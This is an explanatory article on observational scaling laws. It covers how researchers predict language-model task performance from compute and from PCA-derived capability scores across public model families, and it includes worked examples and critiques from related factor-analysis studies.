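# Observational scaling laws: predicting language model capabilities from public model families

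## Why scaling studies pool models from different developers

Observational scaling laws predict how well a language model will do on a task by fitting one curve to the results of many existing models from different developers. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed the method in May 2024 in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* and fitted it to 77 openly available models. In the older and more usual procedure, a laboratory trains a series of models of increasing size in the same way and extends the trend to a size it has not yet trained. Most of the observational method's mathematics comes from that procedure.

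### Loss, compute and the power law

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources that went into it. During training, a language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) over and over across a very large body of text. The loss measures how badly it does so: it is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Villalobos (2023), in *Scaling laws literature review*, traces the modern study of the subject to a paper of 2017 by Hestness and colleagues, who found in several domains that loss falls as a power of the amount of training data. For training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run, a common form of the law is

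L(C) = c / C^γ + h

Here C is the compute, h is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and c and γ are constants that researchers estimate from finished runs. If γ is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the removable part of the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. On a log-log plot, the removable loss falls along a straight line, which is easy to extend. Villalobos adds that the simple power law fits only the middle of the curve. For very small models, the loss stays near the level of random guessing, and it levels off again as it approaches h.

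Developers seldom publish the number of operations used in training, so researchers estimate it as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to calculate how the parameter should change. For Meta's Llama-2 7B, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 7×10⁹ × 2×10¹², or 8.4×10²² FLOP.

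### Why scores call for an S-shaped curve

A model's loss is a poor guide to whether it can write software or answer questions about medicine. Researchers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the share that the model gets right. MMLU, for example, is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%.

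Accuracy on a benchmark such as MMLU has a floor and a ceiling, and neither a power law nor a straight line accounts for them. Across the Pythia models, which Ruan and colleagues include in their collection, training compute rises about 170-fold from the smallest to the largest, but the MMLU score stays near the floor, starting at 25.3% and ending at 25.6%. A line through those points would predict almost no improvement on MMLU at any scale, which the results of larger models contradict. A line that fits the middle of the range well will eventually predict scores above 100%.

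The usual remedy is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. Its inverse is the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. A score of 50% has odds of 1 to 1 and a logit of 0; 75% has odds of 3 to 1 and a logit of about 1.1; 90% has odds of 9 to 1 and a logit of about 2.2. If a series of models goes from 50% to 75% with ten times the compute, a straight line in the raw score predicts 100% after another tenfold increase and 125% after that. A straight line in the logit predicts 90% and then 96%. The scaling law for a bounded score is therefore

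logit(score) ≈ a + b · log C

with a and b to be estimated separately for each series of models and each benchmark. Where guessing earns points, researchers often rescale the score first, so that chance counts as 0.

Changing the curve accounts for the limits but does not reduce the noise. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that, in later work, scaling laws for benchmark performance have been considerably noisier and less reliable than those for loss.

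### Too few sizes in any one family

A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer made by broadly the same recipe. Llama-2, for example, comes in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 2 trillion tokens. Most families come in two versions. The base version has only been pretrained to predict the next token, while the post-trained version has been trained further to make it more useful, for instance by teaching it to follow instructions. Post-training can change benchmark scores, but the compute estimate covers only pretraining. In the data collected by Ruan and colleagues, the base Llama-2 70B scores 69.8% on MMLU and its chat version scores 63.5%, at the same estimated compute. For this reason, they used only base models in most of their analysis.

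Models in the same family are trained with roughly the same recipe, so differences in their scores mostly reflect differences in scale. This lets a developer fit a scaling law to its own series of runs. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), OpenAI did this for GPT-4. It fitted a power law to smaller models, trained with about a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Individual problems did not always get easier with scale, even where the average changed smoothly.

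Few other researchers can afford to train such a series, because the largest model accounts for most of the cost. The 70B model used more than three quarters of the estimated compute for the three Llama-2 models. A fourth model, larger than the 70B by the same ratio as the 70B is to the 13B, would need about four times as much compute as the three existing models together.

Researchers without that budget can use an existing public family, but most have only three to five sizes. Of the 21 families that Ruan and colleagues collected, five have five or more. To test extrapolation from a single family, they fitted curves from compute to score on two of the longest, Qwen1.5 from Alibaba (seven sizes) and OPT from Meta (eight). They used Qwen1.5 for two non-algorithmic tasks and OPT for two arithmetic tasks, and in each family the extrapolation was accurate on one task but not the other. Ruan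 and colleagues concluded that accurate extrapolation typically takes at least five models, and that even then much depends on the particular set-up. Four fits are weak evidence for an exact minimum, but they do show that extrapolation can fail even with seven or eight sizes.

Sparse points also complicate the debate over "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly at a certain scale. On three-digit subtraction, the coefficients that Ruan and colleagues published imply that performance rises from 10% to 90% within roughly a sixfold increase in compute, measured on Llama-2's scale. Llama-2 70B used 5.4 times as much compute as Llama-2 13B. A researcher with one model on each side of such a gap would see one fail and the other succeed, and could not tell a steep but smooth curve from a jump.

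### Two earlier extrapolations

Predicting future scores from published results predates the observational method. Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, used the results of eight models of different sizes from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper to estimate how much better a larger model would do. He plotted scores against the logarithm of the loss instead of against size, because a trend in size would have understated the benefit of scaling up. All eight models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed for an efficient use of compute, so the small models looked disproportionately good. He then used published scaling laws to work out how much compute a given loss would require. This works only if loss is a good proxy for performance on tasks, whatever mixture of size and data produced it, which Finnveden assumed.

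He sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories, rescaled each so that guessing counted as 0 and his estimate of the best possible score as 1, and fitted both straight lines and sigmoids. He warned that with noisy data and few points beyond the midpoint, nobody can tell where a sigmoid will bend. He still thought the sigmoid was the more sensible middle guess, though he suspected it would underestimate performance. Most categories improved at similar, steady rates, but performance on arithmetic and unscrambling words stayed flat in the smaller models and then rose fast. He tentatively concluded that near-optimal scores on these benchmarks would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute, and that five or six would more likely than not be enough.

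All of Finnveden's data came from one developer. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen used public models from several families and fitted their scores as sigmoid functions of compute. His tasks came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests contributed by many researchers. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), compute predicted the aggregate score over many tasks in Owen's study, but not the scores on individual tasks.

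*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) cites several studies in which aggregate scores were more predictable than many single-task accuracies. It also notes that a small model's accuracy on one task can vary considerably between checkpoints, the copies saved during a training run. Some of the scatter is therefore noise that averages out, but this does little to help researchers who care about one particular task, as most do. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), Lourie and colleagues showed in 2025 that most attempts to extrapolate task performance from loss or compute are unreliable.

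### What goes wrong with compute as a common axis

Besides noise, Owen faced the problem that models from different developers can differ in ability even when trained with equal compute. The five base models below, all from Ruan and colleagues' collection, differ in estimated training compute by at most a factor of 1.3. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a short passage.

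| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (10²¹ FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | 66 billion | 0.18 trillion | 71 | 27% | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 2B | 2 billion | 6 trillion | 72 | 42% | 72% | 23% |
| Llama 13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 78 | 48% | 81% | 16% |
| Llama-2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 84 | 44% | 78% | 13% |
| StarCoderBase 15.5B | 15.5 billion | 1 trillion | 93 | 32% | 47% | 34% |

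OPT-66B scores close to chance on MMLU and solves almost no programming problems, but it beats Gemma 2B on HellaSwag. StarCoderBase, which was trained on program code, has the best HumanEval score of the five and by far the worst HellaSwag score. Because the ranking changes from one benchmark to the next, no single adjustment to each model's compute can account for the scores in all three columns.

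Owen applied a correction for overtraining, which Pimpale and colleagues adopted. Developers often "overtrain" a small model, giving it more data than would be efficient for training, so that it takes less compute to run afterwards. The correction uses a published scaling law to estimate a model's loss from its parameter count and number of training tokens, then replaces its actual training compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss. This allows a fairer comparison between models with different ratios of parameters to data. But the formula includes only those two quantities, so a trillion tokens of code count the same as a trillion tokens of encyclopaedia articles.

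To measure how much predictive power remains, Pimpale and colleagues fitted sigmoids to the scores of earlier models and predicted those of later ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.102 when they predicted from corrected compute and 0.068 when they predicted from a single number summarising each model's scores on the other benchmarks. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the summary requires a finished, tested model, while a developer knows the planned compute before training starts. Ruan and colleagues also found, on their own tasks, that a summary of benchmark scores predicted better than compute, and that the number of parameters predicted worst. One exception was the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, which compute alone predicted reasonably well. This fits Owen's result, and Ruan and colleagues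 suspected that averaging had removed the noise.

Developers have also stopped publishing the training compute of most leading models. Researchers therefore cannot place GPT-4 or Claude on a curve that uses compute as an axis, even though these models' benchmark scores are public.

### The premises of the observational method

Ruan and colleagues accordingly put benchmark scores where compute had been. Their method rests on three premises.

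1. A few numbers summarise a model's scores on the standard benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues extract them with principal component analysis, a technique that finds the main directions in which models differ.
2. Those numbers determine the model's score on the target task, the one to be predicted, by way of a sigmoid. Two models with the same numbers should get the same score, whoever made them and however much compute each took.
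3. Families differ only in how compute produces the numbers. Each family has a straight line of its own, with its own slope and intercept, from the logarithm of compute to each capability number.

For a single family, the second and third premises combine into the ordinary sigmoid law in compute, so the older procedure is a special case of the observational one. Across families, every model that has taken the standard benchmarks can contribute a point to the same curve, even if its training compute is secret. This requires a benchmark score to mean the same thing for every model. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions don't account for benchmark questions leaking into the training data (contamination) or for differences in efficiency between models of the same family.

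## A few numbers that summarise many benchmark scores

A language model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, so its scores are partly redundant. The observational method's first premise is that they are redundant enough for a few numbers per model to reproduce nearly all of them, and that the same weights link those numbers to the scores in every model family.

### Building the capability space

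Suppose a researcher puts all the scores in a table B, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each model. Ruan and colleagues assume that

B ≈ γᵀS

S also has a column for each model but only K rows. The K numbers in a column are that model's capability scores, and together they place it in the capability space. The weights in γ link each capability to each benchmark. For benchmark i and model m, the formula reads

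B(i,m) ≈ γ(1,i)·S(1,m) + … + γ(K,i)·S(K,m)

Ruan and colleagues used the scores of 77 base models on eight benchmarks, 616 scores in total. If the premise holds with K = 3, these can be replaced with three capability scores per model and three weights per benchmark, or 231 capability scores and 24 weights.

The rows of γ are orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and any two are at right angles. Therefore S = γB, so each capability score is a weighted sum of benchmark scores. Once the weights are known, anyone can use a new model's benchmark scores to place it in the capability space.

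Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses the weights. The first component, PC-1, is the direction in which the models' scores vary most. PC-2 is the direction at right angles to PC-1 in which they vary most, and so on. Each component accounts for a share of the variance, which here means the models' total squared distance from their average.

Three models and three benchmarks are enough to show the steps. The scores are percentages from Ruan and colleagues' collection. OPT-125M is the smallest OPT model.

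| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | PC-1 | PC-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 26 | 31 | 0 | −42.4 | −3.7 |
| Llama-2 7B | 44 | 78 | 13 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| Llama-2 70B | 70 | 87 | 30 | 34.8 | −6.8 |

The first step is to centre the scores by subtracting each benchmark's average (46.7, 65.3 and 14.3). Llama-2 70B's scores become +23.3, +21.7 and +15.7. PC-1's weights are 0.544 for MMLU, 0.752 for HellaSwag and 0.373 for HumanEval, so the model's PC-1 score is 0.544 × 23.3 + 0.752 × 21.7 + 0.373 × 15.7, or about 34.8. The squares of all nine centred scores add up to 3,240 and the squares of the three PC-1 scores to about 3,067, so PC-1 accounts for 95% of the variance and PC-2 for the other 5%. Three points always lie in a plane, so there is no third component.

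Multiplying PC-1 by the same weights and adding the averages gives estimates of the benchmark scores. For Llama-2 7B the estimates are 51, 71 and 17, and the real scores are 44, 78 and 13. The model is better at HellaSwag, and worse at the other two, than its general level would suggest. Adding PC-2, which has weights of −0.64, 0.66 and −0.39, corrects this difference.

PCA needs a complete table, so Ruan and colleagues first fill any gaps by repeated PCA. If Llama-2 70B had no HumanEval score, they would start with the other two models' average score, 6.5. They would then extract PC-1, calculate the missing score from it (about 10), put that in the gap, and repeat until the value stopped changing or they reached 1,000 rounds. In this example the value settles near 19, well short of the true 30, because two other models give little information about how HumanEval scores relate to scores on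 the other benchmarks. Less than 1% of the scores in the real table were missing, so poor estimates could do little harm there.

When they test predictions, Ruan and colleagues calculate the filling-in procedure and the weights from the training models only, then apply them unchanged to the holdout, so that information about the test models doesn't leak into the capability scores. This precaution can make predictions worse for models unlike the training models, such as the code model StarCoderBase. It scores 32, 47 and 34 on the three benchmarks. The weights from the table above give it a PC-1 score of −14.4, which predicts a HumanEval score of 9. Adding PC-2 raises the estimate only to 13. None of the three training models is unusually good at programming for its general level, so neither component can represent a model that is.

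### Three components and 97% of the variance

Besides MMLU, HellaSwag and HumanEval, Ruan and colleagues' full table included ARC-C and Winogrande for common sense, GSM8K for school mathematics, TruthfulQA for truthfulness, and XWinograd for English and other languages. The first principal component, PC-1, accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three components together accounted for about 97%.

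In a repeat of the analysis on instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, three components accounted for 98.6% of the variance. This higher figure deserves some caution because it comes from only 27 models and seven benchmarks, and the three Claude models had no scores for HellaSwag or Winogrande. Filling those gaps from PC-1 may make the scores look more regular than they are.

The percentages also depend on how the scores are scaled. Ruan and colleagues centred the scores but did not rescale them to give each benchmark the same spread, reasoning that most scores already lay between 0 and 1. Benchmarks on which models differ widely therefore contribute more to the total variance. HellaSwag scores range from 27% to 89%, but TruthfulQA scores only from 32% to 60%. A summary could account for 97% of the variance and still miss much of the variation in TruthfulQA scores. For example,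 it could miss that the TruthfulQA score falls from 48% to 33% between the smallest and largest Pythia models, while the HellaSwag score rises from 27% to 70%.

Ruan and colleagues interpret PC-1 as general capability because it is a weighted average of all the benchmarks. PC-2 emphasises mathematics and programming, and they call it reasoning capability. PC-3 mainly reflects programming. If PC-1 gives every benchmark a positive weight, any component at right angles to it must give some benchmarks a negative weight. A high PC-2 score therefore means that a model is better at mathematics and code than at the other tasks, given its general level, so even a weak model can have a high PC-2 score.

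To check their interpretation of the PCA components, the researchers tried non-negative matrix factorisation, a related technique that allows no negative weights. One component looked like reasoning and another like language understanding, and the components generally rose with compute within each model family, as the PCA components do. But they overlapped, two were visibly correlated, and they had no natural order of importance. PCA ranks its components by variance, which lets a researcher decide how many to keep.

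A component that explains little of the variance can still matter for a prediction. In the formula that Ruan and colleagues fitted for three-digit subtraction, PC-3 has a weight of 39.55 and PC-1 a weight of 5.98. Models differ much less on PC-3, which offsets part of the gap between these weights, but keeping only PC-1 because it explains 80% of the variance would discard most of what distinguishes models on that task.

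### One factor or three?

Other researchers had already found that benchmark scores are correlated. Ruan and colleagues cite a preprint by Ilić in which a single factor explained 85% of performance on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and on GLUE, a leaderboard for language understanding.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, returned to the question with factor analysis, which psychologists use to study human intelligence tests. It treats a set of scores x as

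x = Lf + e

where f contains a few shared factors, L the strength of their effect on each test, and e an error specific to each test. Ilić and Gignac downloaded the results of 3,862 models in March 2024. Many were near-copies of one another, so they removed models with similar scores or similar names until 591 were left. Larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models gave much the same results.

All 12 of their tests correlated positively with each other, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for human intelligence tests. They had expected four separate abilities under a general one, as in a standard theory of human intelligence, but that model produced impossible negative variances. The version that fitted acceptably had a general factor, which explained 65.6% of the variance, and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. They arrived at it only after simpler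 versions had failed, and they had to add three correlations between pairs of tests.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion. They analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of tests from Stanford, and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. These explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, or 82% in total (the individual figures are rounded). With so few models, the fit was poor. The comparative fit index, a common measure, was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. A second, Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, grouped most of the tasks in a similar way.

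Burnell and colleagues also found that instruction-tuned models did better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and worse on language modelling (−0.50). A single score would hide both differences by averaging them.

The gap between 80% for one component and 33% for one factor is partly due to a difference in method. PCA puts as much variance as it can into the first component. Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors, a standard step that spreads the variance out so that each factor relates strongly to some tasks and weakly to the rest. For example, if two components have 80% and 10% of the variance, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two directions with 45% each, even though the models and their scores haven't changed.

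Rotating the components changes their names and the share of variance each explains, but it does not change predictions as long as the researcher keeps all the components. If R is the rotation and S′ = RS are the new capability scores, then any weighted sum βᵀS equals (βᵀR⁻¹)S′, so a regression on S′ will find different weights and make the same forecast. Ruan and colleagues therefore do not need to settle whether language models have one general ability or three related ones.

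### How the sample shapes the answer

The choice of benchmarks has a more serious effect, because no analysis can find an ability that none of the tests measure. Burnell and colleagues included four tasks that measured language modelling directly, such as predicting the next token in English text, and found a language modelling factor. Ruan and colleagues used no such tasks and found no such component. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from parts of MMLU, and the three knowledge tests among them correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. Ilić and Gignac acknowledged that similar tests had probably inflated their general factor. None of the 12 tested programming, so a programming factor could not have appeared.

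The choice of models matters just as much. If the sample runs from tiny models to very large ones, nearly every score will rise with size, and PC-1's share of the variance will be large for that reason alone. Replacing OPT-125M with StarCoderBase in the three-model example lowers that share from 95% to 82%. It also changes the weight on HumanEval from 0.37 to −0.12, so a better programming score slightly lowers a model's score for "general" ability.

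The five base models compared in the previous section used nearly the same compute, so they provide a sharper test. PCA on their MMLU, HellaSwag and HumanEval scores still gives a dominant first component, with 74% of the variance. But its weights are 0.16, 0.77 and −0.62, so it mainly separates models that are good at HellaSwag from models that are good at programming. The second component, with 26% of the variance, has positive weights on all three benchmarks, as one would expect of general ability. There are only five models, and they include an OPT model and a code model, whose scores are bound to differ. Still, the example shows that a large PC-1 need not represent general ability, and that much of the usual PC-1 comes from differences in scale.

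It is hard to say how much of the variation between models is due to scale, because most of these studies measure scale by parameter count. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters, and Burnell and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between the comprehension factor and the logarithm of that number. Squaring these gives 29% and 49%, so at least half the variation on either factor is not linearly related to the measure of size used. But parameter counts leave out the amount of training data, so some of the variation they don't explain is still due to scale. For example, Llama-3 8B and Falcon 7B are nearly the same size, but Llama-3 8B used about 11 times as much compute and scores 66% on MMLU, compared with Falcon's 28%.

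Another difficulty is that many entries on public leaderboards are fine-tuned versions of the same few base models and share those models' strengths. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* accounts for this by treating the base model as a common cause of the scores.

### The objection from construct validity

Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that both factor analysis and observational scaling laws treat model size as if it were ability. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks, for instance, should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a test of sarcasm. If all benchmarks correlate strongly with each other, the scores give no evidence of a separate mathematical ability. The work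 is an Oxford master's thesis that went online in February 2026.

Kearns objects that factor models leave out model size, which affects nearly every score, so the largest factor becomes a stand-in for the number of parameters. He makes the same complaint about PC-1 and adds that PCA has no error term. A benchmark may have peculiarities, such as an odd answer format, that affect some models more than others. Factor analysis can assign these effects to the error term e, whereas PCA treats all variation as potentially shared.

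The second complaint is less serious in practice, because keeping only three components discards the variation in the rest. But PCA keeps the largest variation, whether it comes from an ability or a quirk. For example, PC-3 in Ruan and colleagues' analysis mainly reflects programming, and HumanEval was the only programming test, so the component could represent programming ability, something peculiar to HumanEval, or both. A second programming benchmark would help to separate them.

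Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities model" that combines the two approaches. Each capability depends on the logarithm of a language model's parameter count plus a remainder, and each benchmark score depends on the capabilities plus a benchmark-specific error. He logit-transforms the scores, with a correction for guessing. His data covered 4,395 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The leaderboard stopped taking submissions in March 2025.

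In his first experiment, Kearns compared four factor models, with and without parameter counts and with and without the transformation. In an ordinary factor model, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. He takes this as evidence that the dominant factor was an illusion created by size.

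His own results suggest another explanation, that transforming the scores was enough to break up the dominant factor. The factor model with transformed scores but no parameter counts produced nearly the same three factors, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding parameter counts also did not remove the influence of size from the capabilities, since they still explained 38%, 55% and 42% of the variation in the structured model's three main factors.

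The measures of fit are also mixed. Both models with transformed scores fitted well, and the one without parameter counts had the better comparative fit index (0.984 against 0.978) and smaller errors. But the structured model did better on the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which weigh a model's likelihood against its number of parameters.

The same study also suggests that a general factor remains after controlling for model size. Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve predicting each task score from parameter count, then correlated the residuals across tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Differences in training data may explain some of the remaining correlation, since he controlled only for parameter count.

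The second experiment is more relevant to prediction. Kearns left out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. He then fitted a regression to the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted task and predicted the highest 20%. The table gives the average squared error on the transformed scale and the result for the task where the methods differed most.

| Predictor | Average over 19 tasks | Temporal sequences |
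|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 | 5.879 |
| PCA, five components | 1.473 | 10.087 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.561 | 25.289 |

The structured model had the smaller error on 12 of the 19 tasks. A fair coin would come up heads at least 12 times in 19 tosses about 18% of the time. Kearns reports that the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of the gap between the two averages comes from one task, temporal sequences. Without it, the averages would be 0.89 and 0.99.

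Even if the structured model had clearly beaten PCA, that would not have shown that the error term was responsible, because the structured model also had the parameter counts and calculated its capabilities from transformed scores, while PCA used only the raw scores. A fairer comparison would give PCA the transformed scores too.

The result for parameter count is much more decisive. Predictions from parameter count had more than twice the average error of predictions from PCA, on far more models than Ruan and colleagues had. If the components were only a proxy for parameter count, they could hardly have predicted so much better than parameter count did.

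### What a researcher can use the components for

PCA can show how closely a few weighted sums reproduce a particular table of scores. If the fit is close, the sums can serve as a compact description of the models. Single-number summaries such as the Epoch Capabilities Index compress the scores further. But a close fit does not show that PC-1 is a property of a model independent of the other models and benchmarks in the table. Supporting that claim would require finding similar components with different sets of benchmarks and among models of similar scale.

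A component can predict well even if it mixes ability, size and quantity of data, provided that the mixture relates to the target task in the same way for new models as for old ones. PCA is also more practical than the structured model because it doesn't need each model's parameter count, which developers of closed models rarely publish.

To check whether a new model fits the space, a researcher can calculate its component scores, convert them back into benchmark scores and compare these with the real ones. An error as large as the one for StarCoderBase on HumanEval is a sign that the components leave out something important about the model, and a forecast based on them may leave it out too.

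## From capability scores to a score on a new task

Capability scores become useful when they predict a result outside the table used to compute them. To make that prediction, the observational method relies on its second premise, that a single S-shaped curve relates the capability scores to the score on a target task and is the same for every model family.

### The fitted equation

Ruan and colleagues write the relationship in terms of errors:

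E ≈ h · σ(βᵀS + α)

E is a model's error rate on the target task, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. S contains the model's K capability scores, and β contains a weight for each score. The constant α shifts the whole curve, so it reflects how hard the task is. The sigmoid link function σ turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1, and h scales the result.

In practice they fitted and plotted accuracies, Y = 1 − E. Because 1 − σ(x) = σ(−x), this only reverses the signs of β and α. With the new signs, the formula becomes

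Y ≈ (1 − h) + h · σ(βᵀS + α)

The lowest accuracy the curve can give is therefore 1 − h. Ruan and colleagues added h to allow for differences in how badly the weakest models do, and restricted it to values from 0.8 to 1.0, so the floor can't rise above 0.2. In most of their experiments the best value was 1, which leaves Y ≈ σ(βᵀS + α). The top of the curve is 1 whatever h is, so the formula assumes that a sufficiently capable model would make no errors.

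Their algorithm reaches the fitted curve in five steps:

1. Fill any gaps in the table of predictor benchmarks, B, by repeated PCA.
2. Rescale the scores on the target task to run from 0 to 1.
3. Run PCA on B to get the weights γ and the capability scores S = γB.
4. Find the β, α and h that minimise the sum of squared differences between the real and predicted scores of the training models.
5. Calculate P = βᵀS + α for each model, a single number for its capability on this task, and put it through the sigmoid.

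The algorithm then converts P into equivalent compute, which relabels the horizontal axis without changing any prediction.

Since S = γB, the weighted sum can be rewritten in terms of the benchmark scores, as (βᵀγ)B + α. With eight benchmarks, an unconstrained regression would estimate eight weights. The observational method estimates only three, one per component, and uses the γ from PCA to convert them into benchmark weights. Estimating fewer weights reduces the risk of fitting noise, which is useful when few training models score above chance.

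The fourth step compares scores, not logits, so the models that have begun to succeed at the task largely determine the curve, and those still near the floor have little influence. If the curve predicts 1% for a model that scores 2%, the squared error is 0.0001. If it predicts 50% for a model that scores 67%, the miss is equally large in logits, but the squared error is about 0.028, almost 300 times as much.

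### From two capability scores to an accuracy

One of the target tasks, Persian QA, consists of questions in Persian. The formula that Ruan and colleagues published for it is

logit(Y) = 2.86 · PC-1 + 3.18 · PC-2 − 0.19 · PC-3 − 5.26

PC-3 has so little weight here that the other two scores nearly determine the prediction. With benchmark scores measured from 0 to 1, a model with a PC-1 score of 0.8 and a PC-2 score of 0.4 has a weighted sum of 2.29 + 1.27 − 5.26, or −1.70, and σ(−1.70) is about 0.15. On a test with four options per question, where guessing earns 25%, this rescaled accuracy corresponds to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.15, or about 37% of questions right. A model with the same general capability (PC-1) but a PC-2 score of 0.6 would have a predicted rescaled accuracy of 0.26 instead of 0.15.

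The published formula for two-digit multiplication uses only benchmark scores that Ruan and colleagues list for each model, so it can be applied to the five base models that used nearly the same compute. The table compares its predictions with those of their compute-based curve for the same task.

| Model | Predicted from compute | Predicted from benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | 26% | 10% |
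| Gemma 2B | 26% | 49% |
| Llama 13B | 27% | 47% |
| Llama-2 7B | 28% | 43% |
| StarCoderBase 15.5B | 29% | 34% |

Compute barely distinguishes these models. The benchmark scores put OPT-66B far below the rest, mainly because it scores low on HumanEval and on XWinograd, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. Those two benchmarks have by far the largest weights in the formula.

### Conditional predictions and forecasts

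All of these calculations predict a model's score on the target task from its own scores on standard benchmarks, so someone must already have trained the model and tested it on those benchmarks. In July 2024 Ruan and colleagues revised their paper to emphasise that their predictions are based on benchmark scores and not on training compute. They use "extrapolation" to mean extrapolating from weaker to stronger models, all of which already exist.

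A model that does not exist yet has no measured capability scores, so a forecast must start from predicted ones. A developer with smaller models from the same family could extend the line relating the family's compute to its capability scores. Someone outside the company could extend the trend of published benchmark scores over time. Either way, the final error comes from both the predicted capability scores and the curve that converts them to a score on the new task.

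The second source can easily dominate, so a steep curve may fit existing models closely and still be nearly useless for planning. The formula for three-digit subtraction puts a large weight on PC-3, so an error of 0.05 in a model's PC-3 score changes the weighted sum by almost 2, enough to move the predicted accuracy from 50% to 88%. In the Persian QA formula, an error of the same size in PC-1 changes the prediction by less than 4 percentage points.

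Conditional predictions can save money when the target task costs much more to run than the standard benchmarks, as tests of software agents often do. Researchers can also compare a model's actual score with its predicted one. If the actual score is far lower, the model may have an unusual weakness, or the test set-up may be faulty. But if the target task is cheap to run and the model is available, running the test is better than predicting its result.

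Even if benchmark scores predict existing models' results on a new task better than compute does, they may not forecast future models' results better, because a forecaster must first predict those models' benchmark scores.

### The test on "emergent" tasks

Ruan and colleagues tested the curve on BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent in 2022. The four main tasks were unscrambling words, Persian QA, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Ruan and colleagues used base models, included two worked examples in each prompt, and scored answers using the probabilities the models assigned.

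By default, the training set contained every model that used no more training compute than Llama-2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP). This gave 47 models for fitting and 30 larger ones for testing. Among the test models with known compute estimates, Llama-3 70B used the most, at 75 times the cutoff.

That split made arithmetic performance too easy to predict, because many models in the training set already had nearly perfect scores. The researchers therefore lowered the cutoff for the arithmetic tasks to a quarter of its usual value. They also removed GSM8K from the predictors, since this test of school mathematics may already include the same arithmetic.

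The next table gives the mean squared error on the test models, with scores measured from 0 to 1. The last four columns show results using between one and four capability scores.

| Task | Parameters | Compute | PC-1 | 2 PCs | 3 PCs | 4 PCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 0.075 | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.0045 | 0.0026 | 0.015 |
| Persian QA | 0.027 | 0.0095 | 0.0026 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 | 0.0020 |
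| Three-digit subtraction | 0.52 | 0.075 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.017 | 0.048 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.065 | 0.055 | 0.012 | 0.031 |

Predictions from three capability scores typically miss by about 5 percentage points for word unscrambling, 4 for Persian QA, 13 for subtraction and 11 for multiplication, measured by the square root of the mean squared error. Predictions from compute typically miss by 11, 10, 27 and 33 points on the same tasks.

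The result for Persian QA is impressive because the training models' scores provided so little information about the curve. On the fitted curve, Llama-2 7B has a rescaled accuracy of about 2% and Llama-2 70B about 16%. A curve that also passed through 2% but rose 30% more steeply would put the 70B model at 28%, and the two curves are hard to distinguish using scores near zero. Ruan and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals, which were wider for tasks such as this one, where very few training models beat chance. The observed scores fell inside the intervals. However, the intervals assume a sigmoid, so they don't account for the possibility that a task follows some other curve.

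The fits are also relevant to the debate over emergence, because the curves for word unscrambling, Persian QA and multiplication rise gradually. On these curves, raising the score from 10% to 90% takes between about 80 and 160 times as much compute, measured on Llama-2's scale.

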